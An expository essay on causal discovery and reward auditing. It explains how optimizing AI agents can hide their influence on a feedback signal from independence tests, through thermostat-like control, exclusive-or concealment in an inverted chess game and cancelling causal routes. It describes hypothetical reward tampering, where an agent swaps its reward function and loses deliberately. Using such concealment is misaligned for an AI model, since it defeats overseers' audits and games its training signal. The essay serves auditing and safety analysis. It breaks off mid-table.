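# How optimizing agents hide their influence on a feedback signal, and why independence tests then mislead

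## From an observed independence to a missing causal link

Causal discovery, a branch of statistics and computer science, aims to infer from data which variables influence which. Much of its evidence comes from finding no statistical relation between two quantities, from which an analyst usually concludes that neither causes the other. That conclusion rests on an assumption called faithfulness, which fails for many ordinary systems that hold some quantity steady or push it toward a target. Thermostats and cruise controls are examples, and an AI agent that learns from a score can be one too. When such a system works well, the correlation between its actions and the measured result can vanish, even though the actions help to produce the result.

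Developers train and judge AI agents by a feedback signal, which is any measured score, reward or label, such as the share of software tests that an agent's code passes or a human rater's mark out of ten. Agents sometimes get a high score in a way the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. An auditor checking for this may search the logs for a statistical relation between the agent's actions and its scores, and find none. To conclude from this that the agent has no influence on its score, the auditor has to make assumptions, and explaining them requires some definitions.

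### Graphs and the independences they imply

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, where each arrow represents a direct causal influence. The standard theory forbids loops, so following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it. The variables with arrows into X are X's parents, and the variables that can be reached by following arrows from X are its descendants.

Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026), in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, sort the ways of linking three variables into chains, forks and colliders. In a chain, one variable causes a second, which causes a third. For example, a heater that switches on and off at random warms the air in a room, and the air moves the thermometer. Heater and thermometer vary together, but among moments with the same air temperature, the heater's setting gives no further information about the reading. In a fork, one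 variable causes the other two. A cold night both freezes the pond and raises the gas bill, so ice and gas bills go together over the year, but the relation disappears among equally cold nights. In a collider, two variables cause a third. Sunshine and the random heater both warm the room but are unrelated to each other. Among moments when the room is warm, they become related, because sunshine is more likely to explain the warmth when the heater is off.

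These patterns are enough to define separation in a graph of any size. A path is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Holding a set of variables fixed blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor any of its descendants is in the set. The set separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

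The Markov condition connects the graph to data: variables that the graph separates are statistically independent. Equivalently, each variable is independent of its non-descendants once its parents are fixed. The probability of any full set of values then breaks up into one factor per variable, as Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, sets out:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

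Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data is one the graph implies. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums up the Markov condition as "no correlation without causation" and faithfulness as "no causation without correlation". (This is unrelated to the faithfulness of an AI model's written reasoning, which concerns whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.) Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, write that practitioners generally accept the Markov condition but consider faithfulness more likely to fail.

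### Interventions, policies and reward

Even under both assumptions, passive observation cannot distinguish some graphs. A chain from X through Z to Y, the same chain reversed, and a fork from Z to both X and Y all imply that X and Y are independent given Z, and they imply no other independence. Independence tests therefore cannot tell the three apart, as Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) point out in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*.

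An intervention can show which variable causes the other. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, which cuts the arrows that normally lead into it. Holding a match under the thermometer raises the reading but doesn't warm the room, whereas turning up the heater changes both. In the product above, an intervention replaces only one factor.

Interventions can also be used to define "causal link". Zhang and Spirtes call X a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some change in X alters the probabilities of Y while interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed. They call X a total cause of Y if intervening on X alone changes the probabilities of Y. A variable can be a direct cause without being a total cause, for instance when its effects along two causal routes cancel.

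The graph represents an agent by its policy, the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses an action in each state. A state is the situation the agent is responding to. A policy has full support if it gives every available action a positive probability. In the factorized formula, the policy is the factor for the action, which gives the probability of each action given the action's parents. Replacing one policy with another that uses the same inputs is therefore an intervention in Beretta's broad sense, and forcing one particular action whatever the state is the "hard" version. In reinforcement learning, the feedback signal is the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

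### What a negative test is worth

An independence test checks statistically whether two variables are related, possibly with others held fixed. It starts from the hypothesis that they are independent and rejects it only if the sample would be surprising under that hypothesis. The analyst chooses an acceptable rate of wrongly rejecting independence, often 5 per cent. The test's power is the rate at which it detects a dependence that exists. Failing to reject independence is weak evidence that the variables are independent unless the power was high.

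How much power a test can have depends on whether the auditor holds anything fixed. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) recounts a theorem that Shah and Peters proved in 2020. If a conditional test keeps its false alarm rate at or below a chosen level for every continuous distribution in which the independence holds, then its power, the rate at which it detects real dependence, is no greater than that level against any continuous alternative. This is because a fixed variable can matter in ways too fine to notice. He and colleagues give the example of two quantities that both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The two look strongly related however one tries to account for the third, even though the third explains the whole relation. The theorem doesn't apply to tests that hold nothing fixed or that hold a discrete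 variable fixed, so it doesn't limit an auditor who simply compares actions with scores. An auditor who first holds fixed a continuous description of the agent's state has to assume something about how smoothly the relation varies with that state.

A real causal influence can also produce a dependence too weak to detect in any realistic sample. *When Dependence Disappears*, a 2026 paper on nonlinear systems, calls this "effective independence" and gives a toy example of predators and prey. The effect of predator numbers on prey growth has one sign while the prey population is collapsing and the opposite sign while it recovers. If the system spends equal time in each phase, predator numbers and prey growth look nearly independent in the pooled data, although predators affect prey throughout.

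### The auditor's inference

With these terms the auditor's reasoning can be set down in full.

1. The Markov condition holds for the true causal graph of the agent's action, its score and whatever else affects them.
2. Faithfulness holds for the same graph.
3. The test could have detected a dependence between action and score of the size that matters.
4. The test detected none.
5. So there is no causal link from the action to the score.

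If a powerful test finds no dependence between action and score, the two are independent, or nearly so. Under faithfulness, independence implies that the causal graph separates them with nothing held fixed. No arrow can then run from one to the other, either directly or in a chain through other variables, because that would be an open path.

Causal discovery software makes the same inference thousands of times. The PC algorithm, a standard example, starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line whenever a test finds no dependence between the pair. If a test misses a dependence between two causally linked variables, the algorithm deletes a true link. The assumptions that Averin and colleagues list for such algorithms are close to the auditor's, but also include causal sufficiency, the assumption that no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones. The auditor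 doesn't need this assumption, because a hidden common cause would be another open path between action and score. Faithfulness already excludes open paths between independent variables, provided it holds for the full graph, including hidden variables.

The inference from an observed independence to a missing causal link does not need the Markov condition as a premise. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables and no loops implies no independences, so any data will satisfy the Markov condition for that graph. Zhang and Spirtes make this point, as does Weinberger (2023) in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*. For example, two coins that land in separate rooms are independent, but a graph with an arrow from the first coin to the second still meets the condition. The Markov condition lets the auditor infer an independence from a missing arrow, but the auditor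 needs the reverse inference. The condition is useful when the test finds a dependence and the auditor wants to conclude that some causal connection lies behind it.

Zhang and Spirtes consider a principle weaker than faithfulness that favors simple graphs. Under this principle, called minimality, no arrow can be removed from the true graph without breaking the Markov condition. If two variables are independent and have no common cause outside the pair, minimality is enough for the auditor to conclude that there is no arrow between them. But when something in the environment affects both what an agent does and what score it gets, the auditor has to consider more than those two variables. Every ordering of the larger set has some graph that satisfies both minimality and the Markov condition, so the auditor still depends on faithfulness.

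### An action, a disturbance and a signal

The simplest setting where faithfulness fails has three variables: an agent's action A, a disturbance D and a measured signal S, with the arrows A → S ← D. The disturbance is any influence on the signal other than the action. For a coding agent, A might be the code it submits, S the share of tests the code passes, and D the difficulty of the task. Kennaway describes control systems in much the same way, but calls the action the "output" and the signal the "perception", and includes a fourth quantity, the reference, which is the system's target value for the signal.

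Whether the auditor's inference is sound depends largely on what causes A. If a coin toss picks the action, A and D are independent causes of S, and A and S will usually be visibly related, so the inference is sound. If the action responds to the disturbance or to the signal itself, there is also an arrow into A from D or S. An arrow from S back to A would close a loop, and the usual remedy is to split the variables by time, so that this minute's signal affects the next minute's action.

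The standard example is a room with a thermostat. A is the heater's output, S is the room's temperature, and D is everything else that warms or cools the room, such as the weather, an open window, or the number of people inside. When it gets colder outside, the room begins to cool, the thermostat turns up the heater, and the temperature stays close to 20 °C. Over a winter, the heater's output varies between zero and full power while the temperature hardly changes. An auditor who runs an independence test on the logged values of A and S finds no relation and, by the argument above, wrongly concludes that the heater does not heat the room.

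Faithfulness fails here, because the graph has an arrow from heater to temperature but the data contain an independence that the graph does not imply. The Markov premise still holds, provided the graph includes the weather and splits the variables by time. The sample need not be too small, either. Kennaway sets aside the familiar complaint that weak correlations look like zero in limited data. In a control system, the missing correlation stays missing however much data one collects, and small changes to the system's parameters do not bring it back.

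A thermostat-controlled heater can have a large causal effect on temperature while the two show only a slight statistical dependence. The heater may add fifteen degrees on a January night while the relation in the log amounts to a few hundredths of a degree. A defender of faithfulness could reply that no thermostat is perfect, so some small dependence must remain, and a test with enough power would detect it. For some systems, the test's power probably is the problem. Averin and colleagues judge correct statistical decisions to be arguably the most fragile of their assumptions in practice, which is reasonable for the biomedical data they have in mind. But for a system that regulates the variable being measured, faithfulness looks like the weaker assumption.

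There is a rival diagnosis. Weinberger discusses a proposal by Boone, from 2021, that homeostatic mechanisms violate the ban on loops and leave faithfulness intact. For a graph that ignores time this is plausible, though Weinberger objects that Boone does not specify how to interpret a causal cycle, and that separation, and faithfulness with it, needs a new definition once a graph has cycles. Splitting by time removes the loop in any case, and the problem survives. Zhang and Spirtes draw a furnace and a room's temperature at successive moments, with no cycle anywhere. Whether the furnace is on now is independent of the temperature far enough in the future, although a line of arrows leads from the one to the other. (Their drawing has a flaw, which Weinberger notes: the thermostat in it sets the furnace without ever responding to the temperature.)

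All of this is already known in the field. Zhang and Spirtes cite Cooper (1999) and Hoover (2001) for the view that violations of faithfulness are likely in homeostatic or goal-oriented systems. Weinberger traces examples of such violations back to 1966 and observes that thermostats produce them by design.

Leaving out the arrow from heater to temperature is a mistake even if the temperature stays constant, because a causal graph should also predict what happens when something else changes at the same time. *Data-Mining Probabilists or Experimental Determinists?*, by Richardson, Schulz and Gopnik, makes this point in a dialogue about a drug that removes insulin from the body. A non-diabetic patient's body makes exactly as much insulin again, so it is as if the drug did nothing. A diabetic patient's body cannot make up the loss, so the insulin level falls. A graph with no arrow from drug to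 insulin fails to predict that fall. Similarly, a graph with no arrow from heater to temperature wrongly predicts that the room would stay at 20 °C if someone took the heater out in January.

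## What it can mean for feedback to be independent of behaviour

A coding agent's score should depend on the code it writes, so an auditor who finds a relation between an agent's actions and its scores has not necessarily found a fault. The grading standard, however, should not depend on the agent. This standard is whatever turns behaviour into a score, such as a test suite, a rater's criteria, or a reward function trained on human judgments.

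In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) write the reward at time t as R(Sₜ; Θ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and the parameters Θ determine which reward function is in force. The agent is supposed to change Sₜ but not Θ, which it could change by, for instance, rewriting the program that computes the reward. A score can also be corrupted after the grader has produced it, so the glossary of *REALab* (2020), a framework for experiments on tampering, distinguishes true feedback from observed feedback, the possibly corrupted version that reaches the learning algorithm.

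### Four claims

Someone who calls feedback "independent of the agent" could mean any of these:

- The standard is uninfluenceable. Facts about the environment determine it, and no causal path runs to it from the agent's policy.
- The process that settles the standard is unriggable. Its expected result is the same under every policy.
- The agent's actions and the signal are unrelated in a log recorded under one policy.
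- Part of the reward is exogenous. It comes from things the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather.

Every uninfluenceable standard is unriggable, but the converse is false. None of the other claims implies another. A locked test suite is uninfluenceable, yet the scores it produces depend heavily on the agent's code. The thermostat's log shows no relation between heater and temperature, although the heater warms the room. A commuter who takes the back roads on busy mornings has no effect on the traffic, but the choice of road is still correlated with traffic delays.

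The definitions of "uninfluenceable" and "unriggable" come from Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, who study agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it. A history h is the sequence of actions and observations in an episode. An environment μ gives the probability of each observation, given the actions and observations before it, and a prior ξ gives the probability of each environment. The learning process ρ assigns probabilities to reward functions R after each complete history. It is uninfluenceable if some rule η, which assigns reward functions to environments, satisfies

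P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

for every history and every reward function. The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

For unriggability, let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. (Reward functions can be averaged because they can be added and scaled like numbers.) The process is unriggable if, from any partial history hₘ, the expected value

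Σ_h P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Uninfluenceable processes pass because an agent's evidence cannot, on average, move its beliefs about the environment in a direction it chooses. Averaging P(μ | h, ξ) over the possible histories gives back P(μ | hₘ, ξ), and the policy drops out of the sum.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a missing directed path in a causal graph rules out causal dependence, while a path that is present only permits it. A correct graph can therefore show that a standard is uninfluenceable. But if the graph contains a path from policy to standard, we also need to know the probabilities to tell whether the process is unriggable.

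### A child asks a parent for career advice

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the banker reward function R_B gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function R_D gives 1. The child's only action is to pick a parent. There are four possible environments, one for each combination of the parents' answers, and the prior over them determines which definitions the example satisfies.

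Suppose first that the parents always agree, with an even chance that both would say "banker" or both would say "doctor". Asking either parent reveals an answer that was already fixed. The rule η assigns R_B to the world where both say "banker" and R_D to the world where both say "doctor", so the process is uninfluenceable.

If all four combinations are equally likely, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But no rule η exists, because in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent decides the career. A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" might be in that world, and R_B is now certain, so η has to assign R_B to it. A child who asks the father and hears "doctor" might be in the same world, so by the same reasoning η has to assign R_D to it, and it can't assign both.

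If the child is certain it is in that world, the process is riggable. Asking the mother yields R_B for sure and asking the father yields R_D, so a child who wants a high reward asks the mother.

| Prior over the parents' answers | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the mother | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree; either answer equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable, so also unriggable |
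| All four combinations equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

An auditor could not tell from any number of such episodes whether the parents agree or answer independently, because each parent says "banker" half the time in both cases. The cases differ in what the other parent would have said, which the child never hears.

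That difference can still be harmful. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid where the father stands closer to the starting square than the mother does. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and the agent collects either money (for a banker) or a stethoscope (for a doctor). They treated the mother's answer as correct. With all four combinations of the parents' answers equally likely, the ordinary agent learned to ask the father because he was nearer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but earned 2.45 by the mother's standard, since the parents disagree half the time.

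They compared it with a "counterfactual" agent, which uses the reward function that a fixed default policy would have led to, here walking straight to the mother. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, because what the default policy would have led to is a fact about the environment. The counterfactual agent earned 5.0.

The ordinary agent lost less in the riggable cases. In one of them, both parents were certain to say "doctor", and the agent avoided asking either. Without an answer it stayed evenly split between the two reward functions, so it took the money and counted its reward as 4.9, when by the correct standard it was −0.1. The counterfactual agent fetched the stethoscope for 0.9. Once an agent like the ordinary one has finished training and stopped exploring, it avoids its parents in every episode, so an auditor has no variation in its behaviour to compare with the feedback.

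Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process that humans can modify while it runs will be riggable, so a developer who wants an uninfluenceable standard has to work out much of it in advance. This is hard because the usual reason for learning a reward function is that nobody could write down a good one.

### A coin and an inverted chess game

Another of their examples shows how completely an unriggable process can hide an agent's influence. A coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game and which reward function it gets. On heads, it plays white and its reward function gives 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and its reward function gives 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions assigned to heads and tails, but it can't change which side it plays. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent does best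 by swapping the reward functions and then deliberately losing.

Suppose the agent inverted the rule in 200 of the 400 games in a log, and the coin landed heads in half of those games and half of the others. Ignoring draws, the reward functions would be as follows.

| Agent's action | Coin | Games rewarding a white win | Games rewarding a black win |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Leaves the rule alone | Heads | 100 | 0 |
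| Leaves the rule alone | Tails | 0 | 100 |
| Inverts the rule | Heads | 0 | 100 |
| Inverts the rule | Tails | 100 | 0 |

An auditor who compares only the action with the resulting reward function finds 100 games of each kind whether or not the agent inverted the rule. The action and the reward function are exactly independent, so a larger sample would not reveal a link. If the log also records the coin, the auditor can look at the heads games and the tails games separately. Within each group, inverting the rule always changes the reward function, so knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the reward function.

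An auditor who forces the action from outside but ignores the coin also misses the influence, because the chance of each reward function stays at one half. In Zhang and Spirtes's terms, inversion is a direct cause of the standard but not a total cause. The concealment requires a fair coin. If heads came up 60 per cent of the time, the chance of a reward for a white win would be 60 per cent without inversion and 40 per cent with it, and an auditor could see the difference in a long enough log.

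Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", meaning that the output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Here the reward goes to a black win when either the coin lands tails or the agent inverts the rule, but not both. Brulé (2017) gives a military version in *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships*. A general sends a one-bit message through two lieutenants, one of them a traitor. The general gives them different bits to send a 1 and the same bit to send a 0, choosing at random between the two ways of doing each. Each lieutenant's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message is, yet either lieutenant could reverse the message by flipping that bit.

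Brulé calls one variable invariant to another if no intervention on the second changes the first one's probabilities, and describes two variables that are independent and mutually invariant as completely unrelated. The chess game is a counterexample, because the action and the reward function meet both conditions and the action still reverses the reward function in every game.

Recording the coin helps only because the agent acts before seeing it. Suppose the agent saw the coin first and inverted the rule exactly when the coin landed tails. Every game would then reward a white win. Even with the coin recorded, the log would be the same as one from a setup where inverting did nothing and the reward always went to a white win, because the coin and the action always match. Brulé uses the same pair of models to show that observational data cannot always identify a causal effect. The game is riggable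 when the agent sees the coin first, since its choice then settles the reward function. So the agent can have complete control of the standard even when the log shows no relation between the standard and the agent's actions.

Even the verdict that the original game is unriggable depends on how one describes the reward functions. One could call them "the agent's side wins" and "the agent's side loses" instead of "white wins" and "black wins". The agent then always gets the first without inversion and the second with it, so the process is riggable, although the rewards in every game are unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge more generally, in a footnote, that one cannot tell from the final reward for each history whether the process behind it was riggable. An auditor testing whether an agent affects its standard would benefit from trying more than one description of the standard.

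### When an unriggable process is equivalent to an uninfluenceable one

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse to the rule that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history. The uninfluenceable process may require a larger set of environments and a new prior, but the new prior gives every next observation the same probability as the old one. An agent that maximizes expected reward has the same best policies under both processes.

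In the career example, which has four equally likely worlds, the construction starts with the overall average of the two reward functions, 5.5. For each parent, it then adds the change in expected reward that the parent's answer would cause, which is +4.5 for "banker" and −4.5 for "doctor". The world where both say "banker" gets 14.5, the worlds where they disagree get 5.5, and the world where both say "doctor" gets −3.5. A child who hears "banker" from the mother is equally likely to be in a world with 14.5 or one with 5.5, and the average is 10, exactly the reward R_B gives. Unriggability guarantees that the father's unheard answer adds nothing on average.

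The drawback is that the new rule produces some odd reward functions. In the world where both parents say "banker", it assigns 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D, which neither parent would ever recommend.

The set of environments must be rich enough to specify what would have followed the actions the agent didn't take. The set of all deterministic environments is always rich enough, because each one fixes the observations that would follow every possible sequence of actions.

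An uninfluenceable version of the chess game requires strange worlds, in which the coin's result depends on what the agent does. Worlds that only fix the coin as heads or tails aren't enough, because a heads game needs one reward function if the agent inverts the rule and the opposite one if it doesn't. We can instead use two worlds, each with probability one half. In world W, the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the rule alone and tails if the agent inverts it, and the reward always goes to a white win. In world B, the coin does the opposite, and the reward always goes to a black win.

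The coin still looks fair whatever the agent does, and each combination of action and coin result leads to the same reward function as before. But now the world determines the goal, and inverting changes only which side the agent plays. The agent still inverts and loses the game on purpose.

The theorem therefore offers little reassurance to someone who has shown that a process is unriggable. The equivalent uninfluenceable process may exist only in worlds that nobody believes in, and the agent's behaviour is just as bad in them. To reject the redescription of the chess game, one needs the causal knowledge that the agent's decision doesn't affect the coin, which can't be obtained from the probabilities of the observations.

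### Rewards that are partly outside the agent's control

The remaining claim, that part of the reward is exogenous, is about the score and leaves open who controls the standard. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mobile phone network in which the agent sets the signal threshold at which phones may switch to another frequency band. The agent loses reward for every percentage point of users with low bandwidth. That percentage depends heavily on how many customers are using the network, which the agent doesn't control, so the effect of any one action is hard to see.

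They divide the state into an exogenous part x and an endogenous part e. With a for the action and primes for the next time step, x is exogenous if

P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) × P(e′ | e, x, a)

so that the next x depends on nothing but the current x. Suppose the reward is also a sum of one term that depends only on x and another that may depend on e, x and a. Then the value of the best policy over any number of steps splits in the same way:

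V(e, x) = V_exo(x) + V_end(e, x)

No policy affects V_exo, so any policy that is optimal for the endogenous reward alone is also optimal for the full reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023) relies on the same additive split.

An exogenous standard does not guarantee an exogenous reward. Suppose x includes a rater's criteria, which the agent can't influence. The rater applies those criteria to the agent's work, so the reward depends on x and e together and belongs to the endogenous term.

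Subtracting the exogenous reward usually reduces noise, but not always. By their analysis, it reduces the number of trials needed to estimate a policy's value only if the variance of the exogenous total exceeds −2 times its covariance with the endogenous total. When the two parts tend to offset each other, removing one can leave a noisier signal. The subtraction helped in a simulator built from five days of network data, where agents trained on the endogenous reward converged in 165 steps. By then, an agent trained on the full reward had made 73 per cent of the same improvement, and it needed another 90 steps to catch up.

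When nobody knows in advance which variables are exogenous, Dietterich and colleagues search for them in a database of recorded states, actions, rewards and next states. They look for the combination of state variables x with the greatest variance whose next value x′ is nearly independent of e and a, given x. Then they predict the reward from x by linear regression and treat the remainder as the endogenous reward. The ideal measure of dependence is conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when the independence holds. It is hard to optimize, so they use a measure based on partial correlation instead.

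Partial correlation measures only linear relations, so it can miss an exclusive-or pattern even when every variable is recorded. In the chess game, we can code heads as +1 and tails as −1, and code the action as +1 if it leaves the rule alone and −1 if it inverts it. The reward function is the product of coin and action, with +1 for a white win. In the balanced log of 400 games, the partial correlation between action and reward function, controlling for the coin, is zero, but their mutual information conditional on the coin is one bit, the maximum for two outcomes.

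Even a better measure would not fix the search if the recorded actions varied too little. Suppose a thermostat sets the heater by a fixed rule from the recorded indoor and outdoor temperatures. Holding both temperatures fixed also fixes the heater's output, so the output can add no information about the next indoor temperature. The search could then classify the entire state as exogenous, including the indoor temperature, which the heater affects. In their experiments, Dietterich and colleagues avoided this problem by using an exploration rule that gives every action some probability in every state. They leave open the question of how best to explore in order to find the exogenous part.

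## Cancelling causal routes and the claim that they are improbable

Birth control pills affect a woman's risk of thrombosis, a blood clot in a vein, in two ways. They raise the risk by increasing the level of a clotting chemical in the blood, and they lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely. If the two effects were equally strong, women who took the pill would get thrombosis exactly as often as women who didn't, even though the pill had caused some clots and prevented others. Germund Hesslow introduced the case in 1976, and Zhang and Spirtes use a version of it as their running example.

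Cancellation occurs when two causal routes lead from one variable to another and their effects add up to zero. It can hide a cause in a system where every effect is a simple multiple of its cause, whereas hiding one in the chess game required an exclusive-or pattern.

### Two routes that add up to zero

In the standard model, X affects Y directly and also through a third variable, M:

M = βX + U_M

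Y = αX + γM + U_Y

The coefficients α, β and γ give the strengths of the three arrows. U_M and U_Y stand for all other influences, which are independent of X and of each other. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Y = (α + βγ)X + γU_M + U_Y

so the covariance of X and Y is α + βγ times the variance of X. It is zero exactly when α = −βγ.

For example, let β = 0.5, γ = 0.8 and α = −0.4, and let X, U_M and U_Y each have variance 1. Raising X by one unit raises M by 0.5, which raises Y by 0.4, while the direct route lowers Y by 0.4. The correlation is 0.45 between X and M and 0.56 between M and Y, but zero between X and Y. If the variables follow normal distributions, X and Y are also independent. Yet raising X by one unit while holding M fixed would lower Y by 0.4.

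The PC algorithm infers the wrong graph here. It finds no dependence between X and Y, so it deletes the edge between them. X and Y are correlated when M is held fixed, with a partial correlation of −0.34, and the algorithm interprets this as a collider, X → M ← Y. For the pill, pregnancy and thrombosis, the graph would show thrombosis causing pregnancy, and more data on the same three variables would not correct the error.

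### A surface with no thickness

The best-known defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation almost never happens. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat each possible set of coefficients as a point in a space. For the model above, the space has three dimensions, and the points where α = −βγ form a surface, which has zero volume (Lebesgue measure zero). They prove that in linear models generally, the set of coefficients that produce independences beyond those the graph implies also has measure zero. If the coefficients are drawn at random, the probability of cancellation is therefore zero. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, compares this to hitting one particular line on a board with an infinitely thin dart.

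But volume is a geometric measure, and converting it to a probability requires an assumption about where the coefficients come from. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, illustrates this with rational numbers. Rational numbers have zero total length on the number line, so a number drawn at random from the line would almost certainly be irrational. People still encounter rational numbers all the time because they don't get their numbers by drawing them at random from the line.

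Andersen identifies the hidden premise as the assumption that all values of a coefficient are equally probable, but the argument needs a weaker assumption than that. As Zhang and Spirtes note, exact cancellation has zero probability under any smooth distribution over the coefficients, even one with a tall, narrow peak at the balanced values. Weinberger takes a more exact condition from Steel's *Homogeneity, selection, and the faithfulness condition* (2006), which requires each coefficient to vary continuously, both on its own and given the others. Even when β and γ are known, α must still be free to take a continuous range of values. The premise fails if something sets α based on the combined effect of all three coefficients.

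The difference matters for Andersen's main example, sea slugs that live in estuaries. The water's salinity changes drastically with the tides and seasons, and the slugs keep their internal salt balance steady through several mechanisms, including two ion pumps in their muscle cells. Andersen argues that slugs with badly matched mechanisms died out, so balanced coefficients are far more common among the survivors than a random draw would suggest. This is plausible, but such selection only puts a peak around the balanced values, which can make near-cancellation common. Exact cancellation requires something that fixes one coefficient once the others are given.

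### Coefficients chosen for their joint effect

Steel discusses a city that plans to improve its roads. People drive faster on better roads, so more of them would die in accidents. The city therefore hires more police to enforce the speed limit, but money is short, so it hires only enough to offset the extra deaths. If the plan works, road improvements have no net effect on traffic deaths. Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover had earlier raised the same sort of objection to faithfulness. Zhang and Spirtes think there are good reasons to regard exact cancellation as unlikely, but they name Hoover's case of macroeconomic control as a notable exception.

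An optimizer does what the city does, and it needs no interest in hiding anything. Suppose an agent controls α and wants to keep Y as steady as possible, which means minimizing its variance:

Var(Y) = (α + βγ)² Var(X) + γ² Var(U_M) + Var(U_Y)

The last two terms don't depend on α. The first can't be negative, and it reaches zero at α = −βγ, so the agent chooses exactly the value that removes the correlation. In the example above, the variance of Y is 1.80 when α = 0 and falls to its minimum, 1.64, when α = −0.4. Given β and γ, α now has only one possible value, so Steel's condition fails and the measure-zero argument no longer applies.

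The agent doesn't need to know β and γ. A small increase in α adds a small multiple of X to Y, which changes the variance of Y by roughly 2 Cov(X, Y) times the increase. The agent can therefore keep reducing the variance by adjusting α in small steps, up or down, until X and Y are uncorrelated.

Steel nonetheless defends faithfulness. According to Weinberger, Steel argues that aiming at cancellation does not guarantee it. The planners also need a process that moves the coefficients toward the desired values, and there must be no other factors that randomly move them away again. Steel calls these conditions selection and homogeneity. This is a strong defence for a city, since the planners can't rerun a year with three more officers to see what happens. An AI agent in training is much better placed to achieve cancellation, because it may go through millions of episodes in nearly the same environment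 and correct small errors as it goes.

Weinberger defends faithfulness differently, by arguing that the planners' decision belongs in the model. To make the routes cancel, the planners must respond to the facts that determine how dangerous speeding is. Those facts are then a common cause of the decision and the deaths, and the usual rules of causal modelling require the graph to include common causes. With the decision included as a variable, faithfulness fails only if the routes cancel for every decision the planners could have made. The routes would not have cancelled if the planners had done nothing, because better roads would then have meant more deaths. Weinberger treats the evolved case similarly. A biologist who studies only living animals has selected the ones whose mechanisms balance, and a sample that included dead animals would show the dependence.

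This defence of the principle seems right, but it doesn't help an auditor much. The dependence reappears only in data that include other decisions, and the log contains none if the agent was optimizing throughout. The auditor would need records from earlier in training, or from agents that pursued something else. If the developer discards every agent with an unsteady score, the auditor also sees only the steady ones, which is a biased sample. Weinberger accepts that in practice researchers often lack the variables they need and can't always avoid selection bias.

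Judea Pearl argues that coefficients in different equations vary independently when conditions change, so cancellations should be rare. Weinberger replies that independent variation makes a cancellation a coincidence without making it rare, though it does mean that a mistake will come to light in the long run. An agent that keeps optimizing can keep the mistake hidden. Suppose β rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If α stays at −0.4, X and Y acquire a correlation of 0.06, which a test will usually detect with a couple of thousand observations. If the agent moves α to −0.48, the correlation disappears again.

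### How small a correlation a test can find

The reply that no thermostat is perfect also applies to an agent's choice of α. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (Shalizi, 2021) gives a version of this reply in a student exercise. Every morning a householder measures the outdoor temperature X and sets a heating and cooling system to C, which gives an indoor temperature of X − C plus noise. If C rises by exactly one degree for each degree of X, the indoor temperature is unrelated to the outdoor temperature. But if C rises by only 0.999 degrees, the cancellation is not exact and, in Shalizi's words, "everything works as usual".

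With unlimited data, that is true. To see how much data it takes, note that when the true correlation r is small, the correlation in a sample of n independent observations has a standard error of about 1/√n. A test at the 5 per cent level rejects independence when the sample correlation is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to do so 80 per cent of the time, r must be about 0.84 standard errors beyond that cutoff, so r = 2.80/√n, which gives

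n ≈ 7.85/r²

Detecting a correlation of 0.01 therefore takes about 78,500 observations, and detecting one of 0.001 takes about 7.85 million. In the householder's case, suppose outdoor temperatures have a standard deviation of 10 °C, while errors in setting the system and random fluctuations indoors each have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The miscalibration then leaves a correlation of 0.014 between outdoor and indoor temperature. With one observation each morning, the householder would need 107 years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

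The same formula shows what happens in the two-route example as the agent gets closer to the ideal value of −0.4:

| Direct effect α | Distance from −0.4 | Correlation of X and Y | Observations needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 0.30 | about 90 |
| −0.36 | 10% | 0.031 | about 8,000 |
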